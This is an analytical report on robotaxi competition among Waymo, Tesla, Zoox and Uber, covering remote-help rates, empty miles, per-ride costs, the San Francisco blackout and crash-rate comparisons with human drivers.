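A rider who checks both apps gets the nearest of all 100 cars and waits 1.8 minutes, less than either company can offer alone. The nearest car belongs to the smaller company one time in five, the same as its share of the cars. If every rider did this, the larger company would get no more rides per car than the smaller one, and its size would no longer help it grow. Whether robotaxis end up with one winner therefore depends a good deal on whether riders take a few extra seconds to check both apps.

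The academic models differ mainly in what they assume about this habit. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) assumes the extreme case, in which riders ignore brand and take whichever car is closer. Two companies with equal fleets compete for the same riders, and every ride one company wins the other loses. They compete only over where their empty cars wait. One company, the "Stackelberg" leader, positions its cars first, and the other responds. A leader that always waits in the same places is easy to beat, because the follower can put its cars between the leader's cars and the riders.

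Turan and Alizadeh (2020), in *Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, also consider prices. They compare a single profit-seeking fleet with two competing ones, and derive limits on how far prices, rides served, profits and riders' benefits can differ between the two cases, including when riders are loyal to one company. They show that two competing companies must charge the same prices in equilibrium. In the American market, however, Asplund puts Tesla's fares at about $2 a kilometre and Waymo's at $5.70. Riders may not regard the two services as equivalent, but more likely Tesla is underpricing to attract them and too few riders yet have access to both for fares to converge.

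Rosaia's New York study has the best data, though its cars have human drivers. He tracked idle drivers on the city's two large ride apps over two months in 2019, when one had about 75% of trips and the other 25%. Their average fares were almost identical, at $19.40 and $19.50, and so were their waits, at 3.4 and 3.7 minutes. The smaller app kept its waits short by having two-thirds more idle drivers per trip than the larger app, whose drivers completed about 22% more trips an hour. The advantage of size was too small to drive the second company out, and the shares had hardly moved since 2019, though two other apps had closed by 2021.

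He then simulated other arrangements. A merger would reduce traffic by about 10%, because one network matches riders with nearer cars. But the merged company would raise prices, and riders would lose $82 million a year. If the two apps stayed separate and idle drivers could take requests from both, traffic would fall by 7.5%, prices would fall, and the companies would earn more.

That last arrangement resembles what Uber is trying to build in its app. A customer who orders a car in Las Vegas can get the nearest one, whether from Zoox, Motional or a human driver, which gives small suppliers the density they lack. But in the simulation two apps compete on price, and an Uber that had signed every supplier would have no such competitor. Riders would then face the higher prices of the merger.

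In *Evolution of Ride Services*, Noh, Tunca and Xu model the competition most like Waymo against Uber, between a company that owns its driverless cars and an app with independent drivers. In larger markets, the app often charges more but still has more riders, higher profits and shorter delays, even when its costs are higher. They warn that the arrival of a robotaxi company with high costs can leave the public worse off when customers are impatient.

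One plausible reason apps do so well is that demand varies through the day. In Rosaia's data, New Yorkers took about three times as many trips between 5 and 9 in the evening as between 1 and 5 in the morning. A company that owns enough cars for the evening has most of them idle before dawn. An app can own or hire enough robotaxis for the quiet hours and let human drivers handle the rest, and The Economist reports that Uber expects robotaxis and human drivers to coexist for years. The advantage shrinks as robotaxis get cheaper, because idle cars then waste less money.

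### Where the two sides part

The two forecasts differ first over whether riders will book through an operator's own app or through a network such as Uber's. Waymo opened its Dallas service to everyone through its own app on 4 August, after carrying nearly 150,000 riders from a waiting list since February, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). It did so without Uber's customers, in a city where Uber was planning robotaxis with other partners. Tesla also refuses to sell rides through other apps for now, so the two largest operators are both trying to keep their riders to themselves. If they succeed, Uber will be left selling rides for companies that couldn't find passengers on their own.

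Brooks's forecast is about operators, not apps, so it can hold whether riders book through Uber or through the operators' own apps. Zoox does badly either way. If riders book through Uber, Zoox is one supplier among several. If they book through Waymo's and Tesla's apps, Zoox has to persuade them to install a third app for a service with far fewer cars. It needs riders to like its vehicle enough to request it specifically.

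A second disagreement is over whether the other suppliers will get beyond demonstrations. There was almost no evidence for the many-operator view in the United States until Zoox joined Uber in November and Motional removed its drivers in December. Two launches in three weeks are progress, but they involve only a handful of cars. Tesla was at that stage in the spring, and it had a factory. A fair test would be whether any company besides Waymo, Tesla and Zoox has 1,000 cars carrying the public with no staff aboard by the end of 2028, the date Chung has in effect set for Hyundai. Brooks is right only if they all fail that test. That's possible, given how many have tried since 2015 and how few have succeeded, but it would mean that Hyundai, Uber and several well-funded software companies are all wrong.

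The last disagreement is about how long Waymo's money will last. Asplund estimates that Waymo spends over $5 billion a year more than it takes in. At that rate, the February round and the October loan would last until about the spring of 2030, or run out sooner if losses grow with the fleet. Hagenmaier and colleagues expect operating costs to reach break-even around 2033. Waymo will probably have to raise money again before then, and Alphabet, which put up most of the last round, is the obvious source. The case for Waymo alone assumes that Alphabet will keep funding the losses and that no competitor can afford to do so for as long.

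Uber could pay for its partners' cars for a long time, provided that Waymo and Tesla don't take too many of its riders in the meantime. Its free cash flow was $2.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and a year at that rate would cover Waymo's estimated losses about twice over. Brooks expects funding for all other companies to dry up if Waymo or Zoox stumbles. That is a reasonable fear for a start-up that depends on venture capital, but it applies much less to Uber. A stumble by Waymo would remove the competitor most likely to take Uber's passengers, which would give Uber more reason to keep paying for other companies' cars.

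## Remote help, empty miles and the cost of a ride

If Waymo spends $5 billion a year more than it takes in, it has to narrow that gap, and Brooks expects the human intervention rate to decide whether it does. Filings in California and letters to the US Senate now allow a rough test of his claim. By that test, remote help is cheap on an ordinary day, when cars, empty driving and fares matter more, but it gets expensive when hundreds of cars need help at once.

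### What happens when a car asks for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies who their remote staff were and how often they stepped in. A day later, Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate committee that some of its helpers work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). All seven companies replied. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck that gets no answer should still be able to pull over safely by itself. Waymo's reply has the most detail on how a request works:

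1. The software meets something ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this as a check even when it could carry on alone.
2. A dispatch system gives the question to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request. Some requests ask only whether the cabin is clean.
3. The car keeps working on the problem in the meantime. Waymo says the software settles the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.
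4. If the agent answers first, the software checks the advice against what the sensors currently detect, then follows or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from any other car.

Remote agents take seconds to answer, on average. The check in step 4 has failed at least once. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites federal investigators who found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

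About half of Waymo's remote agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in two Philippine cities. About 70 are on duty at any moment, so Waymo would need roughly 300 people working 40 hours each to cover the whole week. The senior agents, all in the United States, form an Event Response Team that handles collisions, talks to police and riders, and arranges towing. They also have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had been used only in training.

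The 70 are a small part of the workforce. Waymo has a Rider Support team that contacts passengers when a trip stalls, and its depots need mechanics, electricians, cleaners and security guards. The gig workers who shut car doors find the jobs through Honk, an app that tow-truck operators also use. Brooks points out that a human taxi driver does most of these small jobs without anyone organising them.

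### How often cars need help

Every company refused to tell Markey how often its staff step in, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. California's filings provide a partial substitute. Under a rule that the CPUC adopted in 2024, operators report each "stoppage event", in which a car has stopped and can't proceed without outside help. A stop counts toward fleet totals if it lasts at least 30 seconds and appears in reports on individual stops if it lasts at least two minutes. The clock starts when the car stops, even if it stopped for an ordinary reason such as a red light.

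Hubbard found 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote team helped a car between July and September 2026.

| Waymo in California, July to September 2026 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with remote help per 100 rides | 161,824 ÷ 4.08 million rides | 4.0 |
| Miles between stops | 33.3 million miles ÷ 161,824 | 206 |
| Miles driven per ride | 33.3 million ÷ 4.08 million | 8.2 |
| Miles per ride with a passenger aboard | Reported | 4.25 |

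Brooks wrote that remote help is "believed to be every few miles of driving", which seems about 70 times as frequent as in the CPUC count. Both figures could be right, because CPUC leaves out stops of less than half a minute and all help that a car receives while moving. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts seconds, so the count probably misses most of them. It may also include some stops where the car would have continued without help. Waymo (2026) argued to CPUC that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help was necessary.

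Waymo's staffing puts a separate limit on how often humans can answer the cars' questions. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and in February the fleet drove about four million miles a week, or 340 miles per agent-hour. If agents answered a question every three miles, each would handle 113 an hour, or one every 32 seconds without a pause. That is barely possible, and some agents are busy with collisions. Cars may well send questions every few miles, but humans probably answer far fewer.

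Waymo also told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile and would continue to do so. The rate of long stops has not yet fallen, staying at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in the second and third quarters, although two quarters is a short test. Long stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4.0 because the cars drove more miles for each ride.

### What Tesla and Zoox disclose

Tesla doesn't publish how often its cars stop or request help. It has remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto but hasn't said how many, and it files no stoppage reports in California. Tesla's reply to Markey shows that its staff can do more than Waymo's. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, reboot its system and change its destination. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car moving at 2 miles an hour or less and drive it at up to 10. This is remote driving, even if brief, and it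 is commercially appealing because moving a stuck car remotely saves sending a crew.

Zoox calls its remote staff "tacticians" and says they cannot drive the vehicles. It hasn't said how many it employs, but it reports stops to the CPUC. Platform Aeronaut lists 935 stops in Zoox's driverless incident file for April to June 2026, when the company's California fleet drove about 197,000 miles. That works out to one stop every 211 miles, but the true rate is higher because the mileage includes cars with a safety driver and the stop count doesn't.

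Waymo's rate looks almost the same as Zoox's, but the Zoox file covers only stops of two minutes or more. Waymo's total probably uses the 30-second minimum, since fleet totals do. If so, Zoox's vehicles get stuck for long periods more often than Waymo's. That would be normal for a younger service, but it's also a reason to doubt that Zoox could replace Waymo soon.

### Miles with nobody aboard

Between July and September, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Cars with no ride assigned drove about 11 million of those miles, and cars on their way to a pickup drove about 5 million.

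The rise in empty driving interrupted a long decline. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed 86 million miles that Waymo drove in California from August 2023 to December 2025 and found that about 54% had a passenger aboard. That share rose from 36% at the start and levelled off in mid-2025. The time cars spent between trips also fell, to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period.

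| Operator and period | Share of miles with a rider | Empty miles per ride | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, August 2023 | 36% | 5.1 | Abdelhalim |
| Waymo, late 2025 | 55–57% | 2.8 | Abdelhalim |
| Waymo, April to June 2026 | 59% | 2.7 | Platform Aeronaut |
| Waymo, July to September 2026 | 52% | 3.9 | Hubbard |
| Zoox, January 2026 | 25% | 4.9 | Platform Aeronaut |
| Zoox, June 2026 | 43% | 3.2 | Platform Aeronaut |

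Zoox seems to be following Waymo's early path, though its figures include rides with a safety driver. Some empty driving is unavoidable, even with human drivers. Abdelhalim cites an earlier estimate that Uber and Lyft cars drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger. Waymo is a little worse by that standard. It also has to cover the cost of its empty trips, whereas Uber drivers pay for their own fuel and wear.

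Empty miles can also be worthwhile when they shorten the next rider's wait. The fourth quarter will probably be a poor guide to the trend. FutureSearch (2026) reports that California restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November and that Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide by 17 November. This may leave its cars poorly distributed again, as the summer's freeway pause perhaps did.

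### A formula for the cost of a ride

The cost of a ride can be written as:

*C* = (*d* ÷ *s*) × (*V* ÷ *L* + *r*) + *S*

Here *d* is the length of the passenger's trip and *s* is the share of miles with a rider, so *d* ÷ *s* is the total distance driven per ride. *V* is the price of the car, *L* is how many miles it lasts, and *r* is the running cost per mile, which covers electricity, tyres, repairs and insurance. *S* is the staff cost per ride.

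The first two values, 4.25 miles and 52.1%, come from California. Asplund puts the cost of a Jaguar-based Waymo at about $175,000 and the target for its successor at under $50,000. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions that a car costs 50 cents a mile to run and lasts 300,000 miles, which is under five years at the 170 miles a day that Waymo's California cars average.

With the Jaguar, each mile then costs $1.08. The passenger's 4.25 miles cost $4.60 and the empty miles add $4.23. At any price per mile, the empty miles multiply the distance cost by 1 ÷ 0.521, or 1.92.

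Remote help on the counted stops costs little by comparison. If each stop takes three minutes of an agent's time at $30 an hour, it costs $1.50. Four stops per 100 rides then cost $6, or 6 cents a ride.

That leaves out most of the agents' working time. At 400,000 rides a week, three minutes on each counted stop would take 800 of the 11,760 hours that Waymo's agents are on duty, or about 7%. They spend the rest answering shorter questions, dealing with collisions or waiting for a problem, and Waymo pays for all of it. At $30 an hour, the whole remote team costs 88 cents a ride. That is probably too high, since wages are lower in the Philippines, but it's fairer than 6 cents.

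The remaining staff costs are guesses:

- Depot workers spend 45 minutes a day on each car at $25 an hour, which comes to 90 cents a ride if a car gives 21 rides a day.
- Crews visit 4% of stopped cars at $100 a visit, which comes to 16 cents a ride.

| Illustrative cost per ride | $175,000 car | $50,000 car |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the passenger | $4.60 | $2.83 |
| Empty miles | $4.23 | $2.60 |
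| Remote agents, on counted stops | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Remote agents, rest of their time | $0.82 | $0.82 |
| Depot workers | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| Crew visits | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Total | About $10.80 | About $7.40 |

Brooks compares the cost of remote helpers with the driver's wage they replace. A 4.25-mile trip at 15 miles an hour takes 17 minutes, and the gap before the next trip was about 18 minutes at the end of 2025. A driver paid $30 an hour would therefore cost $17.50 a ride. The remote team costs about 5% of that saving, and all the staff in the table together cost 11%.

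His claim would hold for a company whose software was much worse. If its cars needed three minutes of help every three miles, the help would cost about $4 a ride, as much as the Jaguar's empty miles. If they went 12 miles between three-minute stops, it would cost only about $1 a ride, and Waymo's cars go 17 times as far. Tesla has the cheaper car, but it hasn't disclosed how often its software needs help, so outsiders can't tell whether that happens every 10 miles or every 200.

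### The night San Francisco went dark

Averages don't show the days when many cars need help at once. Brooks gives the example of the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, which began with a fire at a substation and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymos were soon waiting at dead traffic signals for an agent's confirmation.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark. Over the next 11 hours, 829 Waymos drive in the affected area. |
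| 2.18 pm | Firefighters head for the substation. One crew has to move a Waymo that is blocking other units. |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out and gets stuck behind a disabled Waymo. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends the service. |
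| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives most of its reports of stuck cars. |

Waymo says its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. It says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The total works out to 145 long stops an hour in part of one city. By comparison, at one stop per 206 miles, the entire national fleet would have made about 116 stops an hour in an ordinary week two months later, including much shorter ones.

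A small overload can cause this kind of trouble. Seventy agents who each take three minutes per request can handle 1,400 requests an hour. If 1,600 arrive, 200 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last one waits almost nine minutes. Some of those cars are stopped in intersections, where they block other Waymos, which then need help too.

The city's account is harsher than Waymo's. In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), SFMTA identified 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. A stuck Waymo delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes, and the mayor contacted the company himself. SFMTA concedes that it's hard to separate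 the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, but believes its staff were too busy to record everything.

Waymo could have avoided some of this by hiring more remote staff. Doubling the remote team would add about 88 cents a ride, which is affordable. Preparing for an earthquake that produced ten times the normal demand would cost nearly $9 a ride if Waymo relied on staff alone, more than the whole cost of a ride in the cheaper car. Waymo chose software, which is more practical. It now gets an alert when questions about dead signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that the cars ask less often. Zoox can also offer fewer vehicles when its tacticians are overloaded, which protects the streets but reduces fare revenue.

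Brooks thinks Waymo had left what amounts to a debugging feature in its cars without enough people to support it. That is a reasonable reading, and the repair was fairly cheap. His question about who pays for such failures is more worrying. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and Brooks asks whether cities will eventually tax the companies for that work. Waymo's costs don't include the time dispatchers spend on hold, so the formula understates what a ride costs everyone else.

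### Fares and losses

Riders have been willing to pay more for a robotaxi. The price-comparison firm Obi found in the summer of 2025 that a typical Waymo ride cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft, according to The Daily Upside's *Robotaxis Break Through Rider Resistance as Operators Vie for Dominance* (2025). The gap is smaller for people who tip Uber and Lyft drivers, since a Waymo has no driver to tip.

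Asplund estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $355 million in February 2026. That is about $17 a ride on Waymo's count of 400,000 rides a week, or $14 on Asplund's count of 500,000. His estimate of Waymo's fare, $5.70 a kilometre, is too high to fit these figures, because an average California trip would then cost $39. That fare may reflect short trips in expensive places. At his figure for Tesla, $2 a kilometre, the average California trip would cost about $14, so Tesla is probably undercutting Waymo by much less than his two fares suggest.

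On these estimates, Waymo already earns more from a ride than the ride costs. Excluding the price of the car, the illustrative cost is around $6, leaving a margin of 56% to 65%. Asplund estimates a margin of about 60% for operators like Waymo, so the invented inputs are at least roughly right.

The premium over Uber accounts for much of that. If Waymo had to match Uber's prices, its $14 to $17 would fall to $10 to $13. A ride in a Jaguar would then roughly break even at the bottom of that range and make a small profit at the top. A $50,000 car would still leave a reasonable margin, so switching to cheaper vehicles matters a lot to Waymo.

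None of this comes close to explaining a loss of $5 billion a year, or about $190 per ride. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock at $30 an hour costs $18 million a year, less than half a percent of the loss. Most of the money must go on research, new cities and new cars. Amazon and Tesla don't publish separate robotaxi results, so nobody can make the same comparison for Zoox or Tesla's service.

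If Waymo's spending stayed the same and each ride cost $7.40 and brought in $17, it would need about ten million rides a week to cover the $5 billion, some 17 times its estimated weekly total for September. That estimate is probably a little too high, because the $5 billion likely includes some car costs already counted in the $7.40. But at today's number of rides per car, the 20,000 cars Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would provide only about three million rides a week.

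Eliminating remote help would save at most 88 cents a ride. Returning to the spring's share of empty miles would save between 63 cents and $1.02 a ride, depending on the car. A price war that forced Waymo to cut its fares to Uber's level would cost it $3 to $4 a ride, and Tesla is best placed to start one.

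## How safe the services are, and how well that is known

A price war would help Tesla little if its cars crashed much more often than Waymo's. Outsiders can judge Waymo's safety record in some detail because the company publishes both its crashes and the miles its cars drive. For Tesla and Zoox, outsiders mostly have crash counts, which are of little use for judging safety without the miles driven.

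### How to compare a robotaxi with human drivers

Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA under a 2021 rule called the Standing General Order. Human drivers report crashes to the police, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that car insurers fund, estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Until 2025, the federal order was so broad that a driverless car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. Comparing the two records directly would make almost any robotaxi look dangerous.

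Researchers therefore compare crashes of the same severity, using outcomes that both records capture fairly well, such as an injury or an airbag going off. They also compare driving on the same roads. Suppose a fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, where human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles, and 20% in suburbs, where they have two. The right benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 injury crashes per million miles, whatever the county average is. Waymo does this calculation for small cells of each city's map and leaves out freeways.

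The remaining correction is for crashes that nobody reports. If the police record *H* crashed vehicles over *K* million miles, and a share *u* of crashes goes unreported, the human rate is

*h* = *H* ÷ (*K* × (1 − *u*))

and the reduction is 1 − *w* ÷ *h*, where *w* is the robotaxi's rate. For injury crashes Waymo sets *u* at 32%, a national estimate from NHTSA, which raises the human rate by 47%.

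The human crash rate, *H*, has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That works out to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using 1.9 would make the human rate look more than 40% lower than it is.

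### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. It publishes the percentage reductions in crashes compared with human drivers and the number of crashes avoided, and the crash counts can be calculated from these figures. It shows its confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals below come from an exact Poisson calculation on the counts, which treats the human crash rate as known.

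| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance alone can't explain gaps of that size, but an error in the benchmark could explain at least part of them. The injury figure is the most vulnerable to such an error because it depends on a correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles and the reduction shrinks from 82% to 74%. The airbag comparison uses no correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so it is the best single figure in the set.

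Waymo avoids the most injury crashes at intersections, where it had 15 compared with 404 expected of human drivers. Its largest percentage reduction, 97%, is in single-vehicle crashes, where it had 2 compared with an expected 72. It had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Its smallest percentage reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, where it had 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the total includes both crashes in which its car hit something and crashes in which another driver hit its car.

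| Area | Waymo's miles, millions | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies little from city to city, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Waymo's especially large advantage in San Francisco is therefore due in large part to how often people crash there, or to how the city's police record crashes. Even compared with the lowest human rate, the one for Phoenix, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would be 66% lower.

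### The studies behind the numbers

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the first comparison of this kind in 2024, covering 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles through October 2023. Their preprint estimated an 85% reduction in injury crashes, and the peer-reviewed version lowered that to 80%, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The published reduction for all police-recorded crashes, including those that only damaged property, was 55%. Waymo's advantage has remained smaller for mild crashes.

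*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by the same group, covers 56.7 million miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's rates with human benchmarks for the same vehicle types, road types and places. The largest reduction was in crashes at intersections.

Insurance claims can capture crashes that were never reported to the police, because someone who wants a repair paid for has a reason to file a claim either way. A team led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers in the same zip codes. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain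 Shift* (2026) reports the follow-up's results as 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Because liability claims depend on who is blamed, these studies come closer than the crash counts to measuring how often a Waymo is at fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published the most independent check in July 2026. Its researchers started with federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where the automation was off. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but not those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 involving Waymos with no driver.

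Waymo had those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with a range of about 60% to 76% when accounting only for chance. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. IIHS found Waymo only 35% better than human drivers in San Francisco and 4% worse in Austin. The Austin result means almost nothing, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would have about two crashes in that distance. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. Waymo's much larger reduction there is for injuries, while IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, which probably explains most of the difference. But the IIHS result still suggests that Waymo's cars in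 San Francisco get into a fair number of minor collisions.

### What critics dispute

Waymo employees wrote most of the research, and the company has a large stake in the findings. Waymo responds that anyone can redo the work. It publishes each crash's federal identification number, the outcome it assigned and the miles its cars drove in each part of the map, and journals have reviewed the method. The IIHS result addresses the conflict of interest better because researchers with no stake in Waymo classified the crashes themselves, though they still relied on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily.

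Another complaint is that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The insurance data partly resolve the complaint. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment and fewer claims.

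Professional drivers are a fairer comparison for a driverless taxi. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers there, counting crashes of all severities. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, but it was based on only about a million miles. Cruise's rate was much higher than both.

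Some of Waymo's advantage in injury crashes comes from empty cars, which have no occupants to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. That is a good reply on severity, but Waymo's rates are per mile driven, including empty miles, and 47.9% of its California miles in the third quarter carried no passenger. If that share held everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider aboard, still 66% below the human rate per mile. Human ride-hail drivers also drive many empty miles, so the full 82% reduction is the right figure for replacing an Uber, and 66% is closer for replacing a trip in one's own car.

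The comparison also covers limited driving conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads. Neither Waymo's data nor its benchmarks include much snow, and the company opened in Denver only in September. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse, since people crash more late at night and taxis do much of their business then. Serious-injury counts for the latest months may rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

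Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but the data are least informative about them. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year over some 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, average human drivers would be involved in crashes that kill about 3.4 people over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. City streets differ from the national mix of highways and rural roads, so the expected number could be somewhat higher or lower.

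So few deaths are expected that even zero deaths would barely be convincing. The table below shows how many miles a fleet must drive to establish that its death rate is below 1.25 per 100 million miles, using the standard 95% upper bound for a Poisson count.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the expected count | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 380 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 500 million |

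Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, for this reason. It has published the human benchmark in advance and says it will make the comparison once it has driven enough miles. At most three of the crashes it counted were fatal, since only three were serious or worse. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so during 2027 it should be able to tell whether its death rate is above or below the human average, unless the two are close.

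In the meantime, Waymo points to a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but Waymo ran the simulation, which covers only the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have had. The software may cause other kinds.

### What is known about Tesla and Zoox

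Tesla's cars in Austin had 17 known crashes between July 2025 and April 2026, according to NHTSA data that 刘 cites. Two caused minor injuries, and one person needed hospital treatment. Every car was a 2026 Model Y with the driving software on and a safety monitor aboard.

Tesla's crash and mileage figures match best for the service's first months, when its monitored cars had at least seven crashes in a little over 250,000 miles. That is about 28 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 58. Waymo's cars in California had 201 collisions between July and September 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data that Hubbard examined. California counts any contact, while the federal order now leaves out many scrapes, so the true gap was probably wider. Seven crashes are a small sample, and Tesla has since replaced that software, but its early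 record was poor for a service with an employee in every car.

For its driverless rides, Tesla cited "zero notable incidents" in the 380,000 unsupervised miles it announced in July, Compton reported. A record with no incidents still puts an upper bound on the rate. If incidents happen at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For 380,000 miles, that is about 7.9 notable incidents per million miles.

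Tesla's 7.9 and Waymo's 6.0 are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Waymo's figure is an observed rate of contacts of every kind, and in about 41% of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. Tesla's figure is an upper limit on a rate that might be close to zero, and it covers only what Tesla considers notable. Tesla could have had several bumps in those miles and still made its statement truthfully.

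At the human rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark, a driver would have about 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles on average, and a 29% chance of having none. Tesla's first safety report, in October, covered 3.1 million miles. A clean record over that distance would lower the upper limit on the rate to about one per million miles. That would begin to be useful evidence, but only if outsiders could apply the definition of the events being counted.

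The federal crash reports do not give the public the same detail about every company. In 2025 Tesla claimed confidentiality for the written accounts of what happened in its robotaxi crashes, and NHTSA blacked them out, while the accounts from Waymo and Zoox were public. A reader could learn that a Tesla had hit a fixed object, but not why. The federal reporting order also doesn't require companies to report their miles, which is why IIHS calculated a crash rate only for Waymo. IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

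Zoox has also driven too few miles, about three million, for even a spotless record to prove much yet. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so they would have fewer than one over that distance. IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles, including supervised test cars, from 2021 to 2024, but could not calculate a crash rate from them. Zoox's July recall covered its whole fleet.

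By the same rule, Tesla and Zoox would each need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that their serious-crash rates are below the human rate. Tesla had at most 7.9 million driverless miles at the start of December and could reach 14 million early in 2027. Zoox will need much longer. To show that it matches Waymo, either company would need about 270 million miles without a serious crash, which is about as far as Waymo has driven.

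### Recalls and the freeway pause

Crash rates exclude dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, but recalls reveal some of it. A recall of a driverless fleet is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars, together with a public filing that describes the defect.

| Filed | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on before it had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm | New software |
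| May 2026 | Slowed for a flooded lane on a faster road but didn't stop | An interim fix |
| June 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | New software |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | None yet; cars stay off freeways |
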